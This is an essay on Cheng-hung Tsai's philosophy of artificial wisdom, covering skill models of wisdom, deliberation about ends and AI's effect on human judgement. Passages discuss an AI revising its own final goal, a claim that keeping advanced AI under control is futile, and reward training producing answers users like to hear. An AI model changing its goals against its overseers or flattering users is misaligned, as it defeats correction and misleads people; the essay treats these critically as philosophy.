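# Cheng-hung Tsai on Artificial Wisdom

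## Practical wisdom, skill and moral machines before 2020

Cheng-hung Tsai is a philosopher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy. In "Artificial Wisdom: A Philosophical Framework", a 2020 paper in *AI & Society*, he argued that practical wisdom is a worthwhile goal for AI design and that a machine could have it in principle and in practice. Practical wisdom is the ability to make good judgments about how to live and to act well, and Tsai calls the same ability in a machine artificial wisdom. He observed that AI researchers had worked on intelligence, morality and consciousness but had paid little attention to wisdom.

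The paper draws on two older discussions. Philosophers had been debating whether wisdom is a kind of expert skill, and a separate group of writers had been asking how to build machines that make moral decisions.

### Wisdom and cleverness

The idea of practical wisdom comes from Aristotle, who called it *phronesis*. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, a person who has it deliberates well about the good life as a whole, not just about health or strength. Learning alone does not make someone practically wise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) recounts Aristotle's view that Thales and Anaxagoras knew difficult and admirable things but were ignorant of what was to their own advantage.

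Aristotle also separated phronesis from cleverness, the ability to find and carry out the means to any end. Cleverness is praiseworthy when the end is noble and villainous when it is bad. The two are easy to confuse because a wise person needs much cleverness. Stichter (2015), in *Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue*, borrows an example from the philosopher Rosalind Hursthouse in which a child is drowning in a fast river. A well-meaning bystander jumps in at once and cannot keep up with the current, while a practically wise one runs along the bank and gets well ahead of the child before jumping in. Both want to save the child, but only the second knows how. A psychopath may also be very good at reading what other people need, but may use that ability to exploit them. The psychopath lacks sound judgement about which ends to pursue.

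Philosophers still disagree about whether a wise agent must also be good. Aristotle held that nobody could be practically wise without being good. The contemporary philosopher Dennis Whitcomb thinks that a deeply evil person could be wise, and so could someone who knew how to live well but was too depressed to care. If Whitcomb is right, we cannot assume that a wise machine would be safe, because wisdom alone does not determine how an agent will behave.

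Among recent accounts of what a wise person knows, the one by Stephen Grimm (2014), in *Wisdom*, is a useful starting point because it is so plain. Wisdom is knowledge of how to live well, and Grimm divides that knowledge into three parts, each of them necessary:

- Knowledge of what is good or important for well-being. Someone who dreads losing a job above all else, then loses it and finds that losing friends or health would have been much worse, has gained some.
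- Knowledge of where one stands in relation to those goods. Grimm imagines a man, Smith, who rightly believes that a loving marriage matters and wrongly believes that he has one, while his own selfishness wears it away. Smith's priorities are sound and he is still a fool.
- Knowledge of a strategy for getting there. The Stoics, for instance, pictured the loss of things beyond their control in order to stop craving them.

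Grimm deliberately leaves open what well-being consists in, and calls the theory "partially articulated" for that reason. The theory also allows for degrees of wisdom, so although almost nobody is fully wise, some people can be closer to full wisdom than others.

Sharon Ryan, another philosopher of wisdom, objects to requiring knowledge and thinks rational belief should be enough. Knowledge requires truth, and Ptolemy's well-reasoned beliefs about the solar system were mostly false, as were many beliefs of nearly everyone who lived long ago. Grimm replies that Ptolemy could be wrong about the planets and still be right about friendship and virtue. He considers a sage trapped in a computer simulation worse off, because the sage mistakes strings of code for friends and so misjudges how far he is from something he values. The reply is fair, although Grimm concedes that people's verdicts on such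 cases are not clear.

Grimm makes two further points that bear on machines, though he does not apply them to machines himself. The first is that being wise about gardening or the stock market does not make a person wise overall. The second is that we can speak of wisdom only where there is real uncertainty about what matters or how to achieve it. "Wise about mathematics" sounds odd because intelligence is enough when a formula gives the answer. Ordinary usage seems to distinguish wisdom from intelligence in the same way. Grimm cites a 2002 study in which Paulhus and colleagues asked North American students and adults for examples of intelligent people and of wise people. Only Oprah Winfrey was on both lists. Einstein and Bill Gates were listed as intelligent, and Gandhi and the Buddha as wise.

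### Wisdom as an expert skill

The skill model of wisdom holds that practical wisdom is, or closely resembles, an expert practical skill. The idea behind it is that if wisdom is knowing how to live, people might acquire it as they acquire other difficult practical abilities. Swartwood (2013) gives one of the fullest arguments for the model in *Wisdom as an Expert Skill*.

Swartwood starts from the choices that wisdom deals with, in which many factors interact, time is short, and carrying out the decision takes feelings and motives that do not come naturally. In any area with choices like these, understanding how to act is the ability to identify, accurately and not by luck, which features of a situation require which response. A good dog trainer, for example, sees that a dog that avoids eye contact needs a treat each time it looks up. If fear or tiredness gets in the trainer's way, the trainer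 must also understand how to manage that. Wisdom is the same ability applied to decisions about how to live, all things considered. When a friend lies to Tamika, who is wise, she sees that honesty between them is what matters here and that she should confront the friend gently but directly.

The other half of the argument is empirical. Psychologists have studied how firefighters and other experts decide under pressure. On the leading model, these experts recognise a pattern from earlier cases and see a good course of action without comparing options. Swartwood argues that their skill is the same type of understanding as wisdom, so research on experts can show what wisdom looks like in real people. He concludes that wisdom includes intuition as well as a substantial ability to deliberate and reflect.

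The argument is strongest on how a wise person reads a situation and weaker on ends. Swartwood defines understanding by reference to the goals of an area, and a firefighter's goals are reasonably clear. Yet he also says that wisdom concerns how to live, not how to live given some goal. A wise person has to work out what serves as the goal in living.

Stichter challenges this point, though he is sympathetic, since he believes that virtues such as kindness are moral skills. He argues that other skills have an essentially fixed end. The aim of chess is to win, and a committed chess expert never has to ask whether chess is worth playing. Suppose a tennis player on her way to a match comes across a car accident and stays to help, knowing that she will miss the match. Her decision draws on practical wisdom, but it doesn't make her any better at tennis. Someone could also become an expert at torture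 and be wholly committed to doing it well, but practical wisdom would require that person to stop.

Stichter is therefore hard to place in the debate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the defenders of a skill-based approach to wisdom, but Swartwood, in a later paper, lists him among the critics of skill models. Stichter (2023) has since suggested that the reflection wisdom requires may be too varied for a single skill and may come from several related ones.

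Tsai acknowledges this difficulty. In "Phronesis and Techne", a defence of the skill model that also appeared in 2020 (*techne* is Aristotle's word for craft or expertise), he grants that a wise person can and should deliberate about the end being pursued. According to the abstract on PhilArchive, someone with an ordinary practical skill cannot do this, or at least does not have to. A skill model that did not explain this difference would describe great cleverness rather than wisdom.

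### The Dreyfus stages

The abstract of Tsai's paper on machines places practical wisdom at the seventh and highest stage in "Dreyfus's model of skill acquisition". The brothers Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer at Berkeley, first set out the model in 1980. *Revisiting the Six Stages of Skill Acquisition* (Rousse and Dreyfus, 2021) restates it with examples from chess, cooking and driving.

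A novice driver applies rules to facts that anyone can recognise, such as a formula that gives the safe following distance at the speed on the dial. An advanced beginner also notices things that only experience teaches, such as the tilted head of a driver who is texting. A competent driver can choose a plan, which makes some features of the road relevant and lets the driver ignore the rest. The same driver, coming off a motorway too fast, considers speed, road surface and traffic, concludes that the car must slow down, and then works out how. A proficient driver simply feels that the car is going too fast, but still has to decide between braking and easing off the accelerator. An expert lifts the foot from the accelerator without having to decide. A few highly motivated people go on to a sixth stage, mastery.

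On this account, people gradually rely less on rules as they move up the scale. They also become less able to explain what they do, so experts often cannot say why they acted as they did. A cook who makes a dish superbly, for example, may be unable to write a recipe for it. This is a problem for anyone who wants to put wisdom at the top of the scale, because people go to the wise for advice and expect to hear reasons.

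The seventh stage, practical wisdom, comes from Hubert Dreyfus's book *On the Internet* (2001). Dreyfus describes it as a general ability to do the appropriate thing, at the appropriate time and in the appropriate way. It differs in kind from the lower stages, which describe progress within one activity, such as driving. Dreyfus thought that people acquire it only as apprentices in the physical presence of their parents and teachers, and that distance learning could produce nothing higher than competence. In *Hubert Dreyfus*, a review of the book, the psychologist Claus Elmholdt offers as a counterexample the young people who become extremely skilled at computer games by practising and competing online.

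Tsai's choice of scale is somewhat ironic because it comes from Hubert Dreyfus, one of the earliest and best-known critics of artificial intelligence. From 1972 onwards, Dreyfus argued that intelligent action depends on having a body, emotions and a place in a situation. His original target, however, was research that gave computers facts and rules in symbolic form. In his own model, such programs are permanent novices. Whether his criticism also applies to machines that learn from experience is a separate question.

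### Tsai's work before 2020

Tsai began studying wisdom after working on language and know-how, and his background included virtue epistemology. Virtue epistemology explains knowledge by a person's abilities or intellectual character, while other theories begin with the properties of individual beliefs. Tsai has taught the subject and written about it in connection with education and the ancient Confucian thinker Xunzi. His 2006 doctoral dissertation at National Taiwan University proposed a "virtue semantics", a theory of linguistic understanding that starts from the speaker as an agent.

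Much of Tsai's early work concerned how speakers understand language. The British philosopher Michael Dummett held that people who understand a language have implicit knowledge of a theory of meaning for it. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, a 2006 article by Tsai took up the "delivery problem" of how this knowledge, which speakers cannot state, produces their grasp of what someone has just said. He then wrote papers on know-how, and later one on moral experts. *Ethical expertise and the articulacy requirement* addresses a dispute between Stichter and the philosopher Julia Annas, who also models virtue on skill. Annas holds that a real expert must be able to articulate the principles behind the skill. Stichter denies this, and the two disagree about cases like the Dreyfus cook, who works without a recipe.

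Tsai's early work in virtue epistemology has only a limited link to artificial wisdom. It provides a way of explaining an achievement by the ability of whoever achieves it, but his 2020 argument about machines is based on skill. His web page *Varieties of Intelligence & Know-How* also suggests that he gives priority to skill, since it groups his papers on language under "linguistic know-how" and those on wisdom under "prudential know-how". His interest in AI first appears in talks. Academia Sinica lists two on AI robots and "moral reasoning", in December 2017 and January 2018, and one in April 2019 on moving from artificial intelligence to artificial wisdom.

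### Moral machines and early calls for wise ones

By the time of those talks, there was already a standard classification of approaches to building an artificial moral agent, a machine that makes moral decisions. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen had developed it in work that includes their book *Moral Machines* (2008). They distinguish three approaches, which can be illustrated with a care robot whose patient refuses a dose of medicine.

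In a top-down design, engineers choose an ethical theory and turn it into a procedure. A utilitarian robot would estimate the benefit and harm of insisting, waiting or calling a nurse, and choose the option with the best balance. A bottom-up design starts without a theory. The robot would meet many such refusals in training and gradually learn appropriate behaviour by being rewarded for acceptable responses. Wallach and Allen prefer a hybrid organised around virtues. Designers can describe a virtue explicitly, but people seem to acquire virtues through experience, so the engineers might specify what kindness and honesty are and let a neural network learn from cases what each requires at the bedside.

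Tsai also leans towards a hybrid, and thinks all three approaches could work for artificial wisdom. But he points out that they concern how to build it and leave open what it is. Wallach and Allen ran into this problem with their own book. They reported that the most common criticism began with "Full moral agency requires" and went on to name something they had left out. Tsai expected the same to happen with wisdom, so his 2020 paper is about what wisdom is, not how to program it.

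Tsai was not the first to use the phrase "artificial wisdom". Ben Goertzel, a researcher on artificial general intelligence, wrote an essay titled "Artificial Wisdom" for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies in 2008. David Casacuberta, writing in *AI & Society* in 2013, wanted artificial wisdom to provide simulations that would help researchers understand what wisdom is and digital tools that would help people become wiser. The tools would make the user wiser, not the machine. Vallor (2017), in *AI and the Automation of Wisdom*, goes further and holds that the only acceptable use of AI and automation is to support the moral and intellectual growth of human beings. Kim and Mejia, in the magazine *Computer* in 2019, looked to Socrates for lessons on how to get from artificial intelligence to artificial wisdom. Davis, writing in the *Oklahoma Law Review* the same year, saw no prospect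 of artificial wisdom.

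## Tsai's 2020 argument that a machine could be wise

In *Artificial Wisdom*, Tsai (2020) explains why a wise machine would be worth having and then answers two philosophical challenges, about whether artificial wisdom is possible in principle and whether it is possible in practice.

### Why a wise machine would be worth having

Tsai is motivated partly by a worry about superintelligence, a machine far more intelligent than any human. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which Tsai cites, the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that such a machine might not share any of the values people associate with wisdom, such as benevolence or humility. In Aristotle's terms, it would be extremely clever, and its cleverness would serve whatever ends it had. A wise machine might be safer, if wisdom rules out wickedness. Tsai notes that some people do not expect superintelligence and that others think it could be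 ethical. He refers readers to Whitcomb, who denies that wisdom rules out wickedness.

A wise machine would also differ from an artificial moral agent. It would go beyond the rule-following of the top-down designs that Wallach and Allen describe, but this does not distinguish it from every moral agent, since a robot that has learned from cases may contain no explicit moral rules. A larger difference is in subject matter. A moral agent has to decide what is right or permissible, while wisdom, for Tsai, is mainly about well-being. Whether to retrain at fifty, for example, may raise no moral question, but people still get it badly wrong. A wise machine would also have to think about the ends it pursues, which a care robot need not do if its trainers have already settled what counts as an acceptable response.

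### The argument against artificial wisdom

The challenge in principle is an argument with three premises:

1. A wise agent can deliberate about the final goal of the domain in which it is wise.
2. An intelligent agent cannot deliberate about the final goal of its domain.
3. An artificial wisdom system is, at its core, an intelligent agent.

It follows that an artificial wisdom system cannot be genuinely wise.

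The final goal of a domain is what the activity is ultimately for, such as health in medicine. On a common view, an intelligent agent takes that goal as given and works out how to reach it. AI designers often follow this view when they give a system a utility function, which assigns a value to every possible outcome. A self-driving car chooses among routes and speeds, but it does not consider whether the journey is worth making. Aristotle similarly thought that people practicing a craft take its goal as given, so a doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal.

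Tsai rejects the premise that an intelligent agent cannot deliberate about its final goal. Whatever his reasons, the premise has a problem, because humans are intelligent agents, and if no intelligent agent could deliberate about final goals, no human could be wise. A defender must therefore mean that intelligence alone does not supply this ability. It is then not enough to say that an artificial wisdom system is intelligent at its core, because people are too. The defender has to add that the system has nothing besides intelligence, which is close to what the argument was supposed to prove.

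Someone could agree that intelligence does not supply wisdom and still believe that machines could be wise. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026), a paper on governing what AI systems optimise, treats wisdom as a separate layer that decides whether the system should pursue a goal at all, while intelligence does the pursuing. The paper appeals to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The thesis does seem to imply that intelligence does not bring wisdom with it, but it denies only that intelligence guarantees good goals. An agent might be able to examine its goals and yet do it badly, or never do it. Orthogonality therefore does not support the premise that Tsai rejects.

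### How an expert deliberates about an end

Tsai had already addressed this difficulty in the debate about human wisdom. In *Phronesis and Techne* (Tsai 2019), published online that June and in print the next year, he defends the skill model against the charge that deliberating about ends belongs to wisdom and not to skill. He calls this the Deliberation Objection in *Wisdom: A Skill Theory* (Tsai 2023). He replies that experts in a field can and should deliberate about its final end. If he is right, some intelligent agents do deliberate about ends, which the argument against artificial wisdom says they cannot do.

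Deliberating about an end can mean working out what it amounts to in a particular case, rather than deciding whether to have it. Ends such as health, a good education or a happy life are too vague to act on without this step, which philosophers call specification. Tsai's paper on machines cites work on it by the philosopher Elijah Millgram.

An invented case shows how specification differs from choosing means. A 78-year-old woman has advanced lung cancer that her doctor can no longer cure. Another course of chemotherapy might give her an extra month, much of it in hospital. Heavy sedation would relieve nearly all her discomfort, but she would sleep through most of the day. Draining the fluid around her lungs and giving lighter pain relief would leave her in some pain but awake and breathing more easily. Chemotherapy is best for her health if health means surviving as long as possible, but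 sedation is best if it means freedom from pain. More medical data would not settle the choice, because the doctor does not yet know what the treatment should achieve.

So the doctor asks the patient what she still hopes to do. Her granddaughter is getting married in three weeks, and she wants to be there and follow what people are saying. The doctor now has a definite aim, to keep her clear-headed and comfortable enough to spend an afternoon away from the hospital. That rules out chemotherapy and heavy sedation. The doctor can then use ordinary reasoning about means, for instance to decide when to drain the fluid so that the patient is at her best on the day. If she becomes too weak to travel, the doctor will have to specify the end again, perhaps as being awake for a visit from the couple.

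The case also suggests why experts should deliberate about ends. If the doctor had aimed only for the longest survival, we would count that as bad medicine for this patient, however skilful the treatment. Kaldjian (2025), writing about practical wisdom in healthcare, similarly wants clinicians and patients to be more deliberate about the goals behind their decisions. Kaldjian connects tests and treatments with goals of care, then with health, and eventually with a flourishing life.

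Other skills leave less room for deliberation about their ends. In chess, as Stichter says, the aim is to win, and there is not much to specify. But Tsai needs only some skills, such as medicine, to include this deliberation in order to show that a skill can include it. Living well is at least as vague an end as health, so in this respect wisdom is more like medicine than chess.

### Specifying an end and questioning it

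The doctor has thought hard about what health means for this patient but has not asked whether health is worth pursuing. Stichter's tennis player, by contrast, sets aside the aim of her skill when she misses her match to help at an accident. The expert torturer is a harder case for Tsai. A torturer could specify the goal of an interrogation with great care, deciding exactly what kind of confession to extract, and would only become more dangerous. If deliberating about ends meant only specifying them, a machine could do it and be clever without being wise.

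Tsai could reply that the domain of wisdom is life as a whole. People seldom need to ask whether to live well, but they do need to ask what living well consists of. A torturer who asked that seriously might conclude that no good life includes torture, and resign. Questioning a narrow end would then be part of specifying a wider one, as it is in the tennis player's decision.

I think this is the best reading of the reply, but it comes at a price.

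It works only for an agent whose final end is the wide one. A machine whose final end was to win at chess or sell advertising could keep specifying that end forever without reaching the question of whether to stop.

### From human experts to machines

Human doctors are imperfect evidence about machines. Their own fear of pain and memories of dying relatives may be what helps them see which version of health matters to a patient. A critic could say that doctors rely on such human experience, and not just intelligence, when they deliberate about ends. If so, the example shows that skill and deliberation about ends go together in people, but not that a machine could combine them.

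Much of specification looks like ordinary reasoning, which supports Tsai's argument. The doctor considered several readings of a vague goal, gathered information and checked the readings against what the patient wanted. None of these steps obviously requires a human body. A language model asked to improve a letter already has to settle on what would count as an improvement, though this is much easier than specifying a goal for a dying patient. The doctor is also a better model for a machine than a sage, because the doctor specifies an end for someone else's life.

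In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) goes further than Tsai and argues that a general AI, one with a general understanding of the world, might change its final goal. Neither philosopher cites the other. Totschnig argues against what he calls the finality argument, which holds that a rational agent judges every possible action by its current final goal and will never give up that goal, because doing so would make it less likely to achieve it. In Bostrom's illustration, a superintelligent AI with the goal of making paper clips converts the whole universe into them.

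Totschnig considers the objection that machines might change their final goals, since people do. Defenders of the finality argument reply that evolution left people with a muddle of instincts and social influences, so they never had a truly final goal to change, whereas a properly programmed machine would have one. Totschnig grants that this reply is plausible in some cases. It is less convincing about the doctor, whose change of aim was good medical practice rather than a malfunction.

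Totschnig argues that an agent understands its goal through its understanding of the world, so what the goal means to the agent can shift as it learns. In an example he takes from the philosopher Steve Petersen, an AI that makes paper clips has used up all the paper and all the people who might use the clips, which raises the question of whether the objects it makes are still paper clips. An AI that decided they were not would have a reason to leave most of the universe alone. Totschnig doubts that more exact language would help, because technical terms depend on scientific theories that may turn out to be wrong. A modern chemist given instructions about phlogiston, a substance that early chemists believed burning things released, would have to guess what the instructions' author wanted.

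This is very close to specification, and Totschnig's opponents already concede some of it. Bostrom and others accept that an AI with the goal of serving humanity would have to learn what that means, and that its eventual understanding would be hard to foresee. They can accept this because the goal stays the same in name. So even if the finality argument is correct, an AI could deliberate about what its final goal means, which is enough to cast doubt on the premise that Tsai rejects.

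Totschnig then argues that a general AI would understand that a goal has authority only if some value or principle supports it, and would therefore adopt only goals that it considered valid. He believes this argument is incontrovertible, but it has a gap. An AI could understand that people justify goals by values, treat this as a fact about people, and keep its own goal without a justification, just as someone can know the rules of a religion in detail and feel no pull to obey them.

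Totschnig concludes that the fear of a paper clip AI and the hope of keeping a human-level or superhuman AI under control are both unfounded. His dismissal of the fear is hard to reconcile with his view that nobody can predict how such an AI will come to see the world, since an AI that gave up the goal of making paper clips might adopt an equally destructive one. The ability to revise a final goal is a sign of wisdom only if the agent revises it well. Tsai says that his paper covers necessary conditions for wisdom, so a machine that could deliberate about final ends would meet one requirement but might still fail others.

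### Davis's objection

The legal scholar Joshua Davis saw no prospect of artificial wisdom. As Tsai reconstructs his argument, moral judgement requires a first-person perspective, which AI cannot have, so AI cannot make moral judgements. Since wisdom involves making moral judgements, AI cannot be wise.

Tsai concentrates on the step from morality to wisdom. Davis assumes without argument that wisdom involves moral judgement. It is also unclear whether "involves" means that moral judgement is a necessary condition of wisdom or one of its parts. Tsai holds that wisdom is primarily about well-being, which philosophers call prudential value, and that wisdom is related to morality, but less directly than Davis thought.

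This shows that Davis needs to argue for his premise, but not that a wise agent could do without moral judgement, which would be hard to believe. Someone considering a job abroad may be thinking only about their own happiness until they remember a father who needs daily care, and a wise adviser would have to notice that the question is now also a moral one. The reply is also hard to reconcile with the worry about superintelligence. A wise machine is reassuring only if wisdom keeps it from wickedness, and it would presumably have to recognise wickedness to avoid it. Davis's premise is therefore harder to dismiss if we expect wisdom to make machines safe.

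### Possibility in practice

Even if a wise machine is possible in principle, engineers may be unable to build one. One obstacle is that a machine meant to help people live well needs an account of well-being, and philosophers disagree about what well-being is. The works Tsai cites include a defence of hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for us in itself, and a theory that well-being is success in reaching one's goals. A machine built on hedonism might advise an exhausted novelist to abandon her book, while one built on the success theory might advise her to finish it.

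Tsai maintains that artificial wisdom is also possible in practice, but he offers a conceptual framework for later research. He addresses what he calls the nature question and leaves the implementation question to engineers, though he warns them that critics may find something missing from their systems, such as deliberation about final ends. Because the paper sets implementation aside, it can remove only conceptual obstacles and gives little idea of how hard the engineering would be.

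It would also be hard to tell whether the engineers had succeeded. Tsai borrows an example from the psychologists Paul Baltes, Judith Glück and Ute Kunzmann, who asked what one should consider and do when a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away. A low-scoring answer calls the idea crazy and says someone must tell her it is impossible. A high-scoring answer agrees that marriage at that age is usually bad, but considers that the girl may be an exception because she is terminally ill, has just lost her parents, or lives in another culture or period. It also considers her emotional state and how to talk to her.

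Baltes and his colleagues in Berlin treated wisdom as expertise in the conduct of life. Their criteria, which Tsai lists in the 2023 book, include rich knowledge about life, attention to its different contexts, and awareness of uncertainty. The second answer does better on these criteria. But as Tsai quotes it, the answer omits the question of whether someone is pressuring the girl to marry, which many people would want to know first. Raters who reward answers for covering many considerations may overlook the absence of one that matters more than the rest.

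Tsai cautions that the example shows a human or an AI performing wisdom, but not the mechanism behind the performance. The mechanism matters for machines because a language model trained on enough advice columns, or on the psychologists' own chapter, might produce the high-scoring answer by imitation. Some engineers may not mind. Tsai assumes that AI researchers are more interested in technology than in how minds work, and quotes the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden in support. But the argument against artificial wisdom was about whether a machine could be genuinely wise, and one good answer cannot settle that. A more informative test would be to change the case, for example by adding that an uncle arranged the match, and see whether the machine changes its answer about what would be good for the girl.

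## Tsai's later work, 2022–2026: what the wise know, and whether to defer to AI

A theory of human wisdom needs an account of well-being, as does a machine built to help people live well. In *Practical Wisdom, Well‐Being, and Success*, Tsai (2022) argued that if we say only that wise people know what is good for well-being, nobody can seriously test or use our theory. He proposed that well-being is attitude success, which means succeeding in what one's desires, aims and other attitudes are about. On this view, a woman who wants to write a novel and stay close to her husband does well to the extent that she manages both.

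### The four conditions

Tsai gave the theory its fuller form in *Wisdom: A Skill Theory*, the short book that followed in 2023. According to the book, a wise person:

1. knows that overall attitude success contributes to well-being or constitutes it;
2. knows the best means of achieving well-being;
3. reliably succeeds at acting and living well in light of this knowledge; and
4. knows why he or she succeeds.

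The 2022 version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, had only the first three and asked for success without the word "reliably".

The word "overall" matters in the first condition because the novelist could succeed in finishing her book and still be worse off if doing so ended a marriage that meant more to her.

The four conditions are necessary for wisdom, but on Tsai's theory, skill in living well is what makes someone wise. He argues for this in two steps. A person is wise if and only if they know how to live well, and they know how to live well if and only if they have skill in living well. He treats the first step as a stipulation about what "wise" means. The second is more controversial because philosophers called intellectualists think that knowing how to do something is a matter of knowing facts, while Tsai thinks it is an ability. He also claims that wisdom is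 a kind of skill, which goes further than saying that wisdom resembles skill but doesn't imply that every skill is wisdom.

Skills have goals, so an expert must know what the goal is and how to reach it, which gives Tsai his first two conditions. An expert must also succeed in reaching it. Someone who knew every fact Michael Phelps knows about swimming but could not move through water would not be a swimmer. Tsai requires experts to succeed reliably, not every time, because even wise people have bad luck.

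Sharon Ryan and Shane Ryan think that this requirement is still too strong. They require only that a wise person be committed or disposed to living well, since the result may be outside the person's control. A reliability requirement allows for a single failure through bad luck, but a wise woman caught in a long civil war might fail at most of what she tries for ten years.

The first condition has a different problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, wise people come from many backgrounds, and it seems unrealistic to expect them all to have a worked-out theory of well-being. Tsai could say that they know such a theory without having put it into words. In *Wisdom as Knowing How to Live Well*, Tsai (2023) mentions a kind of implicit knowledge that people do not have in mind when they act but can retrieve when someone asks. A grandmother who has never heard of attitude success may still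 tell her grandson, when he asks, that he should work out what he really wants from life and not ruin the rest of it for one thing. Her advice is close to the first condition, although a hedonist could say that she was really talking about enjoyment.

The third condition is the hardest to apply to machines. On ordinary assumptions, a system that only gives advice has no life of its own to live well. Tsai quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who said that we would not call someone wise who advised others well but lived foolishly. To apply the theory to an advice-only system, we would have to count its success in helping other people live well, as we do with a doctor.

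### Knowing why

The fourth condition is Tsai's answer to the dispute between Annas and Stichter about whether experts must be able to explain themselves. He thinks wisdom has two levels. The lower is a practical skill of living, and the upper is an articulate skill, which a person uses to explain the practical one. The Dreyfus cook, who cannot write the recipe, has only the lower level.

Tsai takes this structure from Gilbert Ryle, the Oxford philosopher who made famous the distinction between knowing how and knowing that. On Tsai's reading, the facts that experts can state about their work are products of their intelligence, not part of it. A cook may make a sauce well for years before working out why it holds together.

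Annas and others have defended articulacy by distinguishing skill from a mere knack, which gets results that its owner can't explain. Tsai adds an argument that articulacy helps people succeed, considering situations that require a new pattern of behaviour and situations that require an assessment of risk. The argument might go like this. Suppose a father has always calmed family quarrels by joking, but then his daughter becomes seriously depressed and the jokes hurt her. If he knows that they used to work because they showed he wasn't angry, he can find another way to show it. Similarly, a woman considering putting her savings into a restaurant needs to know why her earlier gambles succeeded before she can tell whether this one is like them.

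These cases show that articulacy is useful, but not that it is necessary for wisdom, as the theory requires. Some people may adapt very well by feel, yet they would not count as wise under the fourth condition. Tsai can reply that we expect the wise to give good advice, and a person who cannot say why something worked has little to pass on. But a person who knows why their own life goes well may still give bad advice to someone who wants different things.

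### Wickedness, feedback and emotion

None of the four conditions is about morality. A fraudster may want money and the admiration of other rich people, get both, and know how he did it. In the book, Tsai calls such cases "evil-but-good-for-oneself achievements" and considers whether wisdom is "anti-wicked".

The theory's most obvious reply is to appeal again to the word "overall". Most fraudsters also want friends who know what they are really like and children who respect them, and every new fraud puts those at risk. But this shows only that wickedness usually works against overall success. A fraudster without these desires would lose nothing. To exclude him, the theory would have to restrict the attitudes that count, perhaps to morally decent ones, and wisdom would then depend on morality more directly than Tsai suggested in his reply to Davis. Without that restriction, a machine excellent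 at helping people achieve overall attitude success might be an excellent adviser to the contented fraudster.

The second objection is that wisdom is not an expert skill if such skills require good feedback and living does not supply it. A tennis player sees at once whether the ball was in, and a chess player soon finds out who won, but someone who marries, emigrates or has a third child may never find out whether a different choice would have been better. Stichter has raised a version of this worry about moral matters, where it is hard to tell whether one got things right.

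Tsai questions both premises, that all expert skills need so much feedback and that life supplies so little. Critics say that the goal of living well is too vague to measure success against and that people disagree about what counts as success. Tsai has a good reply to critics who, like Stichter, accept that virtues are skills. The ultimate goal of virtue can also be to live a good life, which is just as vague, so these critics must count both wisdom and virtue as skills or neither. Someone who thinks that neither is a skill can accept that conclusion.

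People do get some feedback from everyday life. A man who interrupts his wife all evening can see from her face that something is wrong and do better the next day. But people most want wisdom for large decisions that they make only once or twice, so they have little chance to learn from the results. This is also a problem for anyone training a machine by rewarding good answers, because somebody has to decide which answers about marriage or emigration deserve the reward. If the users decide, the machine may learn to say what they like to hear.

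The third objection came from psychology. Ute Kunzmann and Judith Glück called for an "emotional revolution" in research on wisdom, because researchers had concentrated on how wise people think and neglected how they feel. Tsai replied in *Phronesis and Emotion* (2024). He denies that emotions or emotional competence are essential to wisdom, but he holds that a wise person feels an emotion if and only if it is strategically rational for that person. Philosophers usually call an emotion strategically rational when having it serves the person's interests or goals. Anger at a landlord who ignores a broken boiler might qualify if it gets the tenant to complain. Tsai says that his account is meant to explain why wise people feel as they do, and that describing their feelings is secondary.

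The rule seems too strict for grief. A widow who weeps for her husband a year after his death may gain nothing by it, but few people would think her less wise. Tsai would need to show that her grief serves some goal, such as staying loyal to what she valued, or count it as a lapse. Emotions may also help people notice things. Hursthouse thinks that practically wise people can see that somebody is hurt despite a smiling front, and it is unclear how well anyone could do that without ever having been hurt. A machine without feelings could still be wise if Tsai is right that emotion is inessential, but if emotion is how we see what matters, the machine would have to get the same information in some other way.

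### Whether practical wisdom exists

Some philosophers doubt that practical wisdom exists as a trait. Christian Miller took this doubt seriously in *Flirting with Skepticism about Practical Wisdom* (2021), which uses honesty as a case study. An honest person already has to judge when a blunt truth is appropriate and how to put it. The main worry is that if honesty includes that judgement, and kindness and courage include their own, a separate trait of practical wisdom would be redundant.

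Tsai replies in "How to Prove Wisdom Exists", forthcoming in the journal *Analysis*. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, he sets out the conditions under which practical wisdom exists and argues that it exists in the same way as any other genuine system. He calls this the System Argument.

His earlier work suggests what he may mean by a system. In the 2023 book he compares an expert to someone equipped with a goal-oriented system. In *Wisdom as Knowing How to Live Well*, he starts from Nozick's list of fifteen things a wise person knows, such as the dangers to avoid and the limits to accept. Nozick could not find a single structure uniting them. Tsai thinks research on know-how can help, because it explains each part of a skill by what it contributes to intelligent action. A compressor, a thermostat and an insulated box make up a refrigerator because together they keep food cold. Similarly,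 the fifteen items might make up one thing because together they enable a person to live well.

Miller could accept this and still say there are several small systems, one for each virtue. The best evidence against him comes from cases where virtues conflict. When a friend asks whether her failing shop has a future, the honest answer may differ from the kind one, and something has to weigh honesty against kindness. Aristotle thought practical wisdom did this.

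### Losing judgement through lack of practice

Tsai and Hsiu-lin Ku, a philosopher at Chinese Culture University in Taipei, turn from the wisdom of machines to what AI may do to the wisdom of its users in *Why AI May Undermine Phronesis and What to Do about It*. The paper appeared online in December 2024 and in *AI and Ethics* the next year. Tsai has since written about the question for general readers, in a column that Academia Sinica (2026) published in its newsletter that August. Its Chinese title is the question of whether people should still think for themselves when AI is smarter than they are.

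Tsai and Ku start from a 2022 paper by Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman, *AI and Phronesis*. Most worries about AI concern its faults, such as bias. Eisikovits and Feldman thought there would still be reason to worry if AI decisions became fairer than human ones, because people keep their practical judgement only by using it. A judge who follows sentencing guidelines or a manager who leaves hiring to an algorithm uses that judgement less. For Aristotle, human beings flourish by exercising reason, so the judge and the manager would lose part of what makes a human life go well even if every decision improved.

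The skill model makes the worry more concrete. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein found that people can develop a skill only if they have an adequate opportunity to learn, and AI may take that opportunity away. It might even take over finding out what matters to a person. Tsai and Ku point out that an AI with access to someone's messages, purchases and health records could rank that person's values without the person reflecting on them at all.

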